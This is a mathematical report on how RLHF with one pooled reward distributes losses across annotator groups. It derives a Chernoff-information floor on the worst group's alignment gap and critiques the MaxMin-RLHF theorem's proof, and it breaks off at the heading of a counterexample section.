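# How much a group of annotators must lose when one policy is trained on a single scalar reward

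## How one reward is trained on the comparisons of several groups

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward function, learns to predict their choices. The language model, called the policy, is then trained to give answers that the reward function scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process called post-training. Other parts teach a model to follow instructions, or reward it for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to an equation. RLHF deals with what no program can check, such as tone, tact, length and how to handle a contested question. People differ on these things, but the standard method fits one reward function to everybody's comparisons and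 trains one policy on it. A group with unusual preferences may therefore like the resulting answers less than those of a policy trained for that group alone.

### From comparisons to a reward

A policy assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x, so a language model is a policy. Engineers first fine-tune a pretrained model on written demonstrations to get the reference policy, π_ref. Annotators then see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, needed about 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and another 31,000 prompts for the final round of reinforcement learning.

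Developers collect comparisons mainly because annotators find it much easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write a good one. But each comparison contains very little information. It records only that an annotator preferred one answer to one alternative, and even when annotators mark how strongly they prefer it, developers usually discard the strength and keep only which answer won.

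The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these choices into scores. Each response has a reward r(x, y), and an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, the annotator picks each with probability 50%. If the rewards differ by 1, she picks the response with the higher reward 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from a model of how the annotator chooses. She perceives the reward of each response plus a random error, and picks the response that looks better to her. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, her choice probabilities follow the logistic formula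 exactly.

The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the level of a reward. Zeng and colleagues note that the data identify a single reward only once the reward of a reference response is fixed. The noise sets the unit of measurement, so an annotator who chooses very consistently looks the same as one who cares a great deal. Some researchers try to separate the two with a choice sharpness b, so that the probability becomes σ(b·(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) review several such models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (they write β for the sharpness, a letter that most RLHF papers use for something else). For an annotator with her own reward, b and the size of r appear only as a product,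 so they cannot be separated using her choices. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model sets b = 1.

Developers fit the reward by maximum likelihood: they look for the function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. This amounts to minimizing the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over the dataset, where y_w is the response that won a comparison and y_l the one that lost. In practice r is a large neural network, usually a language model with a single number as its output. If r is instead a weighted sum of fixed features, then, as Liu and colleagues point out, the whole exercise is a logistic regression on feature differences. For a single pair of responses anyone can do it on paper. The fitted reward difference is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of comparisons that the first response won. A response that wins three times in four gets a lead of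 ln 3, or about 1.10.

### From a reward to a policy

It would be a mistake to train a policy for reward and nothing else. The fitted reward is only a proxy for what people want, and unrestrained optimization tends to turn up responses that score well and please nobody. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

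KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x)·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that are rare under π_ref. The quantity to maximize is the regularized reward

F_r(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

averaged over prompts. The KL weight β sets the price. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one leaves it free to chase reward.

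This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives line by line. Define

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β),

where Z(x) only serves to make the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r = β·log(π_r/π_ref) + β·log Z. Put this expression in place of r in the regularized reward, and the terms in π_ref cancel. For one prompt, what remains is

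F_r(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_r).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only if π equals π_r. So π_r is the unique best policy, and its regularized reward is β·log Z. We get π_r by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

Training multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is their reward difference. An error of 0.5 in that difference shifts the odds by a factor of 1.65 when β is 1, and by a factor of 148 when β is 0.1. For this reason, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, warns that mistakes in combining people's preferences can look minor in the reward and still grow large once a policy optimizes against it.

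No laboratory computes π_r exactly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Some approximate it with reinforcement learning. Others use direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO expresses the reward through the policy, using the same logarithm as above, and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. It has the same trouble with conflicting groups. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO replaces an explicit reward with an implicit one and still contains no theory of whose preferences count.

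### Several groups in one dataset

So far we have assumed that all annotators share one reward. If they don't, the standard fit treats their disagreement as additional random error in the Bradley–Terry model. Lambert lists whether such disagreement is noise or signal as an open question in the field.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, who went on to prove a lower bound on what a minority loses, describe the population as a set of groups. Group u supplies a fraction η(u) of the comparisons, its group share, and its members prefer y to y′ with probability p_u(y ≻ y′ | x). Shuffle all the comparisons together, and the chance that y wins is the pooled choice probability

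p(y ≻ y′ | x) = Σ_u η(u)·p_u(y ≻ y′ | x).

The pooled reward is the reward that maximum likelihood fits to this mixture. A group's share is its fraction of the comparisons, so a group that makes up a third of a product's users but supplies 5% of the comparisons has a share of 0.05.

For Chakraborty and colleagues, p_u is the fraction of the group's members who prefer y. To calculate a loss one needs a further assumption, which *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) adopts for what it calls human types: each group has a reward function of its own, the group reward r_u, and chooses by the Bradley–Terry model, so that p_u = σ(r_u(x, y) − r_u(x, y′)). The closed-form solution then gives each group its group-optimal policy,

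π_u(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r_u(x, y)/β),

where the sign ∝ means "equal after rescaling". A group is of course an average too. If its members disagree among themselves, r_u may describe them as badly as the pooled reward describes everyone, and any loss that one calculates for the group will hide losses inside it.

Chakraborty and colleagues measure preference diversity, or how much two groups disagree, by the total variation distance between the groups' choice probabilities. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. A comparison has only two outcomes, so for one pair of responses the distance is |p_i − p_j|. It is 0 if the two groups have the same choice probabilities and 1 if each always picks the response the other rejects.

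### What the alignment gap compares

The alignment gap of group u under a policy π is

Gap_u(π) = F_{r_u}(π_u) − F_{r_u}(π).

Both terms use the group's own reward, the same reference policy and the same β. The gap is never negative, because π_u is defined as the policy that maximizes the first term. Chakraborty and colleagues apply this definition to the policy produced by pooled training, but it works for any policy.

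The gap compares a group's reward under the shared policy with its reward under its own best policy, rather than with the other group's reward, because the level of a reward is arbitrary. Adding 10 to everything the minority's reward function assigns would make the minority look far better off than the majority without changing any of its choices. The 10 cancels in the gap because it appears in both terms. The gap also leaves out disadvantages that sharing a policy did not cause. Some groups want things that the reference policy hardly ever produces, and would score poorly even with a policy built for them.

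Gaps of 0.3 for two different groups may not be equally bad, because each is measured in its group's own units. Treating them as equal requires an interpersonal comparison of utility, a long-disputed assumption that Lambert mentions as one way around the impossibility theorems of social choice theory. A group with a gap of zero does as well as it would under a policy trained for it with the same penalty, but that can still be poor if the penalty is heavy.

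### Two groups and two responses

The smallest case that shows all of this has one prompt and two responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of ½, and β and b are both 1. A majority, with 80% of the comparisons, values A above B by 2, while a minority, with the other 20%, values B above A by 2.

| | Share of comparisons | Reward of A minus reward of B | Probability of choosing A |
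|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 2 | 0.881 |
| Minority | 20% | −2 | 0.119 |
| Pooled | 100% | 0.987 (fitted) | 0.7285 |

The two groups' choice probabilities are σ(2) and σ(−2), and the preference diversity is the distance between them, 0.762. Mixing the probabilities 80 to 20 gives 0.7285, which has log-odds of 0.987. The pooled reward retains only these log-odds from the two groups.

With these settings, the majority's group-optimal policy gives A with probability 0.881, the same rate at which the majority's annotators choose it. The two happen to match because the reference is uniform and β and b are both 1. At β = 0.5, the annotators would still choose A at the same rate, but the majority's group-optimal policy would give it with probability 0.982.

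The conflict here is harsher than many real ones because no compromise between A and B can satisfy both groups. Chakraborty and colleagues used the same 80/20 split in an experiment with film reviews, where the majority wanted positive sentiment and the minority wanted brevity, so a short, cheerful review could satisfy both.

### Conflict, fitting and missing information

A shared policy, one that answers every user by the same rule, must assign a single probability to A. The majority's ideal is 0.881 and the minority's is 0.119, so at least one group falls short of its own optimum. This shortfall, the loss from conflict, would remain even if the developers knew both group rewards perfectly.

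Fitting the single reward to comparisons adds a further discrepancy. If the developers knew both groups' rewards, were willing to add them across groups, and wanted the highest average, they would train on the share-weighted difference, 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Maximum likelihood gives 0.987 instead, because it averages the groups' choice probabilities, and the logistic curve that relates rewards to probabilities is not a straight line. The discrepancy favours the minority here, but it doesn't have to. With more than two responses, the fitted reward can also rank them in a different order than the share-weighted average would. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that the fitted reward ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how it fares against all the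 others.

The remaining loss comes from missing information. A dataset in which A wins 72.85% of the time could come from these two groups, or equally from a single group of like-minded annotators who value A above B by 0.987 and sometimes choose B. If each annotator makes one comparison and has no group label, the two datasets look the same, although one of them contains a minority that would much rather have B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator. A better fitting procedure cannot recover this information, so the shortfall in average utility remains until someone collects different data. Theorists express the worst-case shortfall as a ratio called distortion.

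## The loss that no shared policy can avoid

The loss from conflict is the part that remains even if the developers know both groups' rewards exactly. A short calculation gives its size by expressing the alignment gap as a distance between policies. The problem is then to find one policy that is not too far from either group's optimal policy.

### The gap as a divergence

Take a single prompt, and let Z_u be the constant that makes the probabilities of π_u add up to one. As with any reward, the closed-form solution gives r_u = β·log(π_u/π_ref) + β·log Z_u. Put this into group u's regularized reward, and π_ref cancels. For any policy π, well trained or not, this leaves

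F_{r_u}(π) = β·log Z_u − β·KL(π‖π_u).

If π is π_u itself, the divergence is zero and the group gets β·log Z_u. Subtract the one from the other, and

**Gap_u(π) = β·KL(π‖π_u).**

With many prompts, both sides are averages over prompts. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026), a paper on learning rewards by trial and error, proves a version of this result for a policy that is optimal under some other reward R. In the notation used here, the gap is β·(log Z_u − log Z_R) plus the average of R − r_u over the policy's responses. Expanding β·KL(π_R‖π_u) with the closed forms of the two policies gives the same expression.

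The identity assumes the standard penalty, KL(π‖π_ref). Some researchers penalize the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), instead. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) shows that the gap is then β times the average of t − 1 − log t over the reference policy's responses, where t = π(y)/π_u(y), so the floors below would be different. Inexact training matters less. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that common algorithms optimize only approximations of the regularized reward, but the identity holds for whatever policy they produce.

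KL divergence is asymmetric, and in the direction used here, a group loses much more when the shared policy gives answers the group can't stand than when it leaves out answers the group likes. If the shared policy never uses a style that the group's own policy would use half the time, and otherwise keeps the group's proportions, the gap is β·log 2, or 0.69β. If the shared policy instead gives half its answers in a style that the group's own policy would use once in a thousand answers, the gap is 2.76β.

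### The floor for two groups

Developers can always reduce one group's gap to zero by training for that group, so no positive lower bound on the minority's loss holds for every shared policy. The larger of the two gaps does have a lower bound. By the identity, its smallest possible value is β times the minimum over π of max(KL(π‖π_1), KL(π‖π_2)).

The larger of two numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them. So pick a weight λ between 0 and 1 and write out the average:

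λ·KL(π‖π_1) + (1−λ)·KL(π‖π_2) = Σ_y π(y)·[log π(y) − λ·log π_1(y) − (1−λ)·log π_2(y)].

The last two terms in the bracket contain the logarithm of a geometric mean of the two policies. The geometric mean doesn't sum to one, so divide it by its sum:

C(λ) = Σ_y π_1(y)^λ·π_2(y)^(1−λ), and π_λ(y) = π_1(y)^λ·π_2(y)^(1−λ)/C(λ).

The policy π_λ is the normalized geometric mixture. In terms of it, the average above equals

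KL(π‖π_λ) − log C(λ).

A divergence is never negative, so under any policy the average and the larger divergence are both at least −log C(λ). This holds for every λ, and the bound is strongest at the λ that minimizes C(λ).

A policy does reach that bound. C equals 1 at both ends, λ = 0 and λ = 1. If the two policies differ, log C is strictly convex and dips below zero in between, so it has a single lowest point λ*. The slope of log C at λ is

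Σ_y π_λ(y)·log(π_1(y)/π_2(y)) = KL(π_λ‖π_2) − KL(π_λ‖π_1),

and at λ* it is zero. The mixture π_λ* is thus equally far from both groups' policies. Their weighted average is −log C(λ*), and since the two distances are equal, each of them must be −log C(λ*) as well. Therefore

**min over π of max(Gap_1(π), Gap_2(π)) = −β·log [min over λ of Σ_y π_1(y)^λ·π_2(y)^(1−λ)].**

The quantity that multiplies β is the Chernoff information of π_1 and π_2. The result is standard in information theory, and *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves both the formula for the weighted average and the minimax statement. In *Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families*, Nielsen (2022) describes Chernoff information geometrically, as the radius of the smallest KL ball that encloses both distributions. He also gives a simple bisection search for λ*, which starts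 at ½ and repeatedly halves the interval, moving λ towards whichever policy is further from the mixture.

The floor can also be understood in terms of statistical testing, where Chernoff information originated. Suppose someone sees a series of answers to the same prompt, all from the majority's policy or all from the minority's, and has to work out which. With the best test, her chance of error falls roughly as exp(−n·D) with the number of answers n, where D is the Chernoff information. If a handful of answers is enough to tell the two policies apart, any compromise between them will involve a large loss.

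The compromise policy is an ordinary RLHF policy. Substitute the closed forms of π_1 and π_2 into the geometric mixture, and the factors of π_ref combine into one:

π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp([λ·r_1(y) + (1−λ)·r_2(y)]/β).

This is the optimal policy for the reward λ·r_1 + (1−λ)·r_2. Developers who knew both rewards and λ* could reach the floor by setting λ = λ* and training on that single scalar reward with the usual algorithm.

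With many prompts, the floor is β times the maximum over λ of the average of −log C(λ) across prompts, using the same λ for every prompt. This floor can be lower than the average of the prompts' separate floors, because a policy can favour one group on the prompts that group cares about most and compensate the other group on other prompts.

### The 80/20 example in numbers

In the example with responses A and B, the group-optimal policies give A with probabilities 0.881 and 0.119. These policies mirror each other, so λ* is ½ and the geometric mixture gives A and B equal probability. C(½) is 2·√(0.881 × 0.119) = 0.648, so with β = 1 the floor on the loss is −log 0.648 = 0.434.

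| Reward the policy is optimal for | A minus B | Probability of A | Majority's gap | Minority's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's reward | 2 | 0.881 | 0 | 1.523 |
| Share-weighted average | 1.2 | 0.769 | 0.049 | 1.123 |
| Pooled reward | 0.987 | 0.728 | 0.085 | 0.999 |
| Equally weighted average | 0 | 0.500 | 0.434 | 0.434 |
| Minority's reward | −2 | 0.119 | 1.523 | 0 |

If the minority values B at 2 and A at 0, its own policy gives it a regularized reward of log(½ + ½·e²) = 1.434. The policy trained on the pooled reward chooses B 27.2% of the time, for an average reward of 0.543. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.108 leaves 0.435, so the minority's loss under the pooled reward is 0.999. The reference policy, which has no preference training, would have given the minority a regularized reward of 1, so by this measure training on everybody's comparisons made the minority worse off than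 no training on comparisons.

Moving from the pooled policy to the floor would raise the majority's gap by 0.349 and lower the minority's by 0.565. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the developers want to minimize. The pooled policy is nearly optimal for the average gap weighted by group share, at 0.268, since no shared policy gets below 0.264. But it achieves this by putting almost the whole burden of the conflict on the minority. The pooled reward equals the majority's reward weighted by 0.747 plus the minority's weighted by 0.253, so the minority counts for slightly more than its 20% share.

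The floor depends on π_1 and π_2, which depend on the groups' rewards, the reference policy and β. It doesn't depend on each group's share of the comparisons, so it would be 0.434 whether the minority supplied half of them or one in a thousand. The shares only affect which policy the training selects, and thus how far above the floor the larger gap lies.

An exact formula is useful because general-purpose bounds can be very loose here. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the gap is at most 1/β times the mean squared error of the reward used in training, provided that reward is never below the true one. Adding a large enough constant to the pooled reward always meets this condition without changing the policy. For the minority in the example, the resulting bound is 6.5, while the true gap is 1.00.

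### Groups that do not contradict each other

The loss has a floor of 0.434 when whatever pleases one group displeases the other. The floor stays above zero even when the groups merely care about different things.

In a stylized version of the film reviews that Chakraborty and colleagues used, each review is cheerful or gloomy and short or long, and the reference policy produces the four kinds equally often. The majority assigns a reward of 2 to cheerfulness and is indifferent to length, while the minority assigns 2 to brevity and is indifferent to tone. A short, cheerful review earns the highest reward from both groups, yet the floor is 0.194 when β = 1.

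The loss comes from the penalty. The majority's own policy moves away from the reference only to become more cheerful. A shared policy must also move towards brevity, which adds to the penalty without benefiting the majority. The best compromise is cheerful 73% of the time, whereas the majority's own policy would be cheerful 88% of the time. This loss disappears as β goes to zero, because the policy can then give short, cheerful reviews every time without a penalty, but the loss from a flat contradiction remains. An alignment gap at a positive β can therefore combine loss from real conflict with loss that arises only because the penalty limits how far the policy can move.

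### More than two groups

The argument extends to any number of groups. Give group u a weight w_u, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. The smallest possible value of the largest gap is

−β·log [min over w of Σ_y Π_u π_u(y)^(w_u)],

and the policy that reaches it is the normalized weighted geometric mean, which is optimal for the reward Σ_u w_u·r_u. The lower bound follows as before, because the largest gap is at least any weighted average of gaps. To show that some policy reaches it, one needs Sion's minimax theorem, which allows one to swap the order of the minimum over π and the maximum over w. It applies because the weighted average is convex in π and linear in w.

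At the solution, every group with a positive weight has the same gap, which is the largest of any group, and groups with a smaller gap have zero weight. If the A/B example gains a third group that is indifferent between the responses, the floor stays at 0.434 however large that group is, because the uniform policy is the one it would choose. The weights w therefore identify the groups that are hardest to reconcile, unlike η, which gives each group's share of the data. If developers set the weights to the group shares instead of searching for the worst-case weights, the same expression gives the lowest possible share-weighted average gap, which was 0.264 in the two-group example.

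The term "Chernoff information" can mislead here. For several distributions, as Nielsen notes, the literature on testing uses the smallest pairwise value, because the two most similar hypotheses are the hardest to tell apart. When groups share a policy, the most dissimilar pair is the hardest to accommodate, so the floor is at least the largest pairwise value and can exceed it. Suppose three groups each value a different response at 2 and the others at 0, with a uniform reference and β = 1. Any two groups could share a policy that leaves each with a gap of 0.378, but any policy shared by all three leaves at least one group with a gap of 0.474 or more.

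### Without a penalty

The identity isn't useful when β is zero. Each group's own policy then always gives its favourite response, so the divergence from it is infinite for almost any other policy, and zero times infinity is undefined. The loss is still easy to calculate directly.

Suppose there are K groups and K responses, and each group values its own response at 1 and the others at 0. A shared policy gives group u's response with probability π(y_u), so the group's gap is 1 − π(y_u). The K probabilities sum to 1, so at least one is no larger than 1/K, and some group therefore has a gap of at least 1 − 1/K. The uniform policy gives every group exactly that gap, so the bound is tight.

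*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common groups. The paper calls a fixed distribution over responses a "lottery" and uses "policy" for a rule that may depend on the user. In the example, every lottery has an average utility of ½, whether it mixes the responses or always gives the same one. A policy that depends on the user's group can achieve 1. Using one lottery for everyone therefore loses half of the achievable utility with two groups, and 90% with ten.

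This is the worst case, and it depends on the absence of any tolerable compromise. Add one response that every group values at 0.8, and a policy that always gives it leaves no group with a gap above 0.2. With the penalty restored and a uniform reference over the K responses, the floor in the example without a compromise is

β·log[(e^(1/β) + K − 1)/K] − 1/K,

which tends to 1 − 1/K as β goes to zero.

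### One reward allows as much as one policy

The scalar reward does not explain the floor on the group's loss, although RLHF's critics often blame it. They are right that a single number per response is too poor a description of people who want different things.

Take any policy π that gives every response a positive probability wherever π_ref does, and define a reward from it:

r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

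Then π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) is π(y). These probabilities sum to one, so Z is 1 and the optimal policy for r is π. Every such policy is the optimum of some scalar reward, and that reward is unique up to a constant for each prompt. DPO is based on this correspondence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, therefore claims to train a policy directly "without reinforcement learning or loss of generality". Policies that give some responses zero probability are limits of policies that don't, so they cannot go below the floor either.

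A lower bound on the loss therefore holds for every scalar reward if and only if it holds for every shared policy. Developers may keep ten reward models, run a vote among them, or write a constitution for the model to follow, but if the result is one policy that answers everyone by the same rule, some scalar reward would have produced it, and the same bound applies. Only a policy that treats groups differently can have a loss below that bound.

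This includes methods designed as alternatives to the single reward. Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning a reward for each group and then maximizing the smallest regularized reward, by repeatedly training on whichever group is currently worst off. The smallest of several numbers is also their smallest weighted average, so the goal is to maximize over π the minimum over w of Σ_u w_u·F_{r_u}(π). Because the weights sum to one, this sum equals the regularized reward for the single reward Σ_u w_u·r_u. Sion's theorem allows the maximum and minimum to be swapped, so the max-min policy is the optimal policy for one particular weighted mean of the group rewards.

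Separate rewards are still useful, because nobody could find the right weights without them. The pooled comparisons yield one scalar reward, but usually not the one those weights would give. Real reward models are also less flexible than this argument assumes. If the reward has to be a weighted sum of a few fixed features, training on it cannot produce some policies, and the loss from the best achievable compromise can be above the floor.

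### The largest gap and the smallest reward

The max-min policy and the policy that reaches the floor are each optimal for some weighted mean of the group rewards, but the weights can differ greatly. Since F_{r_u}(π) = β·log Z_u − Gap_u(π), the two policies are the same if every group has the same best attainable value β·log Z_u. In the A/B example, both are the uniform policy if each group values its favourite response at 2 and the other at 0.

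Adding 10 to both of the majority's rewards changes neither its choices nor the gap of any given policy. But it puts the majority's regularized reward far above the minority's under any reasonable policy, so maximizing the smaller of the two means serving the minority alone. The max-min policy then gives A with probability 0.119, and the majority's gap rises to 1.523.

Comparisons don't determine the level of a reward, so anyone who maximizes the smallest reward has to set the levels by convention, for instance by setting some reference response to zero for every group. Which group counts as worst off then depends on the convention. Minimizing the largest gap amounts to setting the levels so that each group's best attainable value is zero. That choice needs no outside information, but it gives no extra consideration to a group that would do badly even under its own policy. Under either goal,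 the units of the two groups' rewards still have to be comparable.

The same two goals appear in statistical decisions under uncertainty, where the unknown is the state of the world rather than the group. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), on choosing treatments from imperfect data, distinguishes the worst-case outcome from the largest shortfall from the best policy, which it calls regret and takes from Manski (2004). Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) apply the distinction to RLHF in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They train one policy to keep its worst regret small over a set of rewards close to the fitted one. Judged by a separate reward not used in training, their method reached a peak score of 1.43. Training against the worst absolute reward instead gave a peak of only 0.79, below the 1.20 and 1.27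 of two standard algorithms without either protection. Their experiment concerns errors in a reward model, not groups of annotators, and their training objective has no explicit KL penalty, so the scores don't measure any minority's loss. They do show that the choice between the two goals can change the trained model substantially.

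## The MaxMin-RLHF theorem and its proof

Under the policy trained on the pooled reward, a small group can lose far more than the floor requires. Chakraborty and colleagues published a lower bound on that loss at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), to their knowledge the first such result for RLHF. Their bound rises as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences differ more from everyone else's. Both trends are correct, but the published inequality is false for groups that disagree only slightly. A corrected proof gives a valid but much smaller bound. The paper's experiments don't depend on the theorem.

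### The lemma and the theorem

The theorem applies to rewards that are weighted sums of features, r_φ(y, x) = ⟨φ, ψ(y, x)⟩, where ψ(y, x) is a list of numbers describing response y to prompt x, and φ contains their weights. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) notes that RLHF theorists often assume this form, and that in experiments the features generally come from the last layer of the frozen fine-tuned model. The weights are φ* for the pooled reward and φ_u for group u's own reward.

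Lemma 1 of Chakraborty and colleagues bounds the distance between the two sets of weights:

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u))/(4D).

Here D is an upper limit on the length of any feature vector, and η(u) is the group share. The diversity coefficient ε measures how far group u stands out, as seen from some other group j:

ε = TV(p_u, p_j) − max over k ≠ u of TV(p_k, p_j),

where TV is the preference diversity between two groups. Group u must lie further from j than any other group does, or ε isn't positive and the lemma doesn't apply. In the proof, they pick the group at the greatest distance from the others and call it the minority, whatever its share. With two groups, j is the only other group and lies at distance zero from itself, so ε is simply the preference diversity. In the example with responses A and B, it is 0.762.

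Theorem 1 turns the distance between weights into a loss. For the policy trained on the pooled reward,

Gap_u ≥ λ_ψ·ε(1 − η(u))/(64β²·L_π·D²).

λ_ψ is the smallest eigenvalue of ΨᵀΨ, where the rows of the matrix Ψ are the feature vectors of all responses. It is zero if some change in the weights leaves every reward the same, and the bound is then trivial. L_π is 1/c, where c is a positive number such that every response has probability at least c under both the pooled policy and the group's own policy.

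### Why the pooled weights differ from the group's

Maximum likelihood brings the fitted choice probabilities as close as possible, in KL divergence, to p, the mixture of the groups' choice probabilities. If some weights φ* reproduce the mixture exactly, the fit recovers them. Chakraborty and colleagues call this implicit averaging. They assume that such weights exist and that the data are unlimited. Such weights always exist for a single pair of responses with different features, but they usually don't for three or more responses, because a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is rarely a Bradley–Terry model itself. As for unlimited data, Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the original framework has no statistical guarantees.

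A small change in the weights can only change the choice probabilities a little. The logistic function has a slope of at most ¼, and two feature vectors differ by at most 2D in length, so for any pair of responses

|p_φ*(y ≻ y′) − p_φu(y ≻ y′)| ≤ (D/2)·‖φ* − φ_u‖.

The Lipschitz step implies that if the pooled choice probabilities are far from the group's, the weights must be far apart too. The paper uses 2D where D/2 would do, so its final bound is valid but weaker than it could be.

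The triangle inequality then shows that the choice probabilities do differ. For any group j,

TV(p_u, p) ≥ TV(p_u, p_j) − TV(p, p_j).

The mixture is at most as far from j as the groups are on average, so

TV(p, p_j) ≤ η(u)·TV(p_u, p_j) + (1 − η(u))·max over k ≠ u of TV(p_k, p_j).

Subtracting gives TV(p_u, p) ≥ (1 − η(u))·ε. With the slope of D/2, the distance between the weights is at least 2ε(1 − η(u))/D, which is eight times the printed bound. So the lemma is correct if the pooled fit is exact.

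If A has the feature ½ and B has the feature −½ in the A/B example, the single weight is the reward difference and D is ½. The minority's weight is −2 and the pooled weight is 0.987, so they are 2.987 apart. The printed lemma guarantees a distance of at least 0.305, and the sharper constant raises that bound to 2.44.

### An earlier version of the lemma

An earlier version of the paper gave a different lower bound, with a weighted average of preference diversities in place of ε:

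‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ (1/(2D))·Σ_k η(k)·TV(p_u, p_k).

In the revised version of their paper, Chakraborty and colleagues thank Rui Yang and Han Zhao for finding a bug in the lemma. The bug is probably that the earlier proof drops the absolute values from the definition of total variation. Without them, the sum of p_u − p over both outcomes of a comparison is always zero, since both sets of probabilities add up to one. The proof then treats the distance to the mixture as equal to the average distance to the groups, but it can be smaller because groups on opposite sides cancel out.

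Suppose 40% of the comparisons come from people who choose A nine times in ten, 40% from people who choose it one time in ten, and 20% from people who choose it half the time. The first two groups' preferences cancel, so the pooled probability is 50%, the same as the last group's. The true mismatch for the last group is therefore zero, but with features of ±½ the earlier lemma gives a lower bound of 0.32. With only two groups, this cancellation can't happen, and the earlier lemma is correct.

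The earlier theorem also had L_π in the numerator, although its proof divides by L_π. L_π grows without limit as some response becomes rare, so the error can be large. In the A/B example with β = 0.5, the earlier theorem gives a lower bound of 17 on the minority's loss, which is actually 1.58. The revision moved L_π to the denominator, but the earlier proof ended with a squared diversity, and the corresponding term in the revised proof has no square.

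### The proof of the theorem, step by step

The objections below are this report's own. The ICML proceedings page for Chakraborty and colleagues' paper lists no erratum, and a web search found none. Mukherjee and colleagues criticize the method for a different problem, its poor performance when the minority supplies few comparisons.

The proof begins with strong concavity. A group's regularized reward peaks at its own optimal policy, and as the policy moves away from the peak, the reward falls at least as fast as a parabola. Chakraborty and colleagues set the curvature of that parabola to 1 and get Gap_u ≥ ½‖π − π_u‖², where each policy is a list of probabilities. But all the curvature comes from the KL penalty, so it must be proportional to β. The correct inequality is

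Gap_u ≥ (β/2)·‖π − π_u‖².

It also follows from the exact identity Gap_u = β·KL(π‖π_u) and Pinsker's inequality, a standard lower bound on KL divergence. The printed version is too strong when β is below 1.

The next step replaces probabilities with their logarithms. If no probability is below c, the logarithm has a slope of at most L_π = 1/c, so |log π − log π_u| ≤ L_π·|π − π_u| for each response. The proof requires the square of this inequality, which has a factor of L_π². The paper divides by L_π instead of L_π², so it overstates the bound by a factor of 1/c.

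The logarithms then give way to rewards, through the closed-form solution for the optimal policy. For each response,

log π − log π_u = (r_φ* − r_φu)/β − (log Z* − log Z_u).

The printed proof drops the second bracket, which contains the normalizing constants. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the policy unchanged, so the group loses nothing, but the printed step would count the constant as a loss.

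Centring the features solves this. From each feature vector, subtract the average feature vector of all responses to the same prompt. The normalizing constants shift every entry for a prompt by the same amount, and a sum of squared deviations is smallest when taken from the mean. So whatever the constants are,

‖log π − log π_u‖² ≥ ‖Ψ̃(φ* − φ_u)‖²/β² ≥ λ̃·‖φ* − φ_u‖²/β²,

where Ψ̃ contains the centred features and λ̃ is the smallest eigenvalue of Ψ̃ᵀΨ̃. With many prompts, average the matrices Ψ̃ᵀΨ̃ over prompts before taking the eigenvalue.

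Centring also affects comparisons between groups' rewards. Adding the same vector to every response's features changes no one's choices, but it shifts each group's reward by a different amount. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the linear form makes these comparisons well defined even though annotators' choices leave the level of each group's reward open, but it does so only by convention.

The last mistake is the most damaging. Equation 49 of the revised proof bounds the gap by a multiple of ‖φ* − φ_u‖², so the bound from Lemma 1 should be squared, giving ε²(1 − η(u))²/(16D²). Equation 50 instead has ε(1 − η(u))/(16D²), which squares the denominator but not the numerator. Since ε(1 − η(u)) is less than 1, this makes the bound too large, and the error grows as the disagreement shrinks.

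### A counterexample

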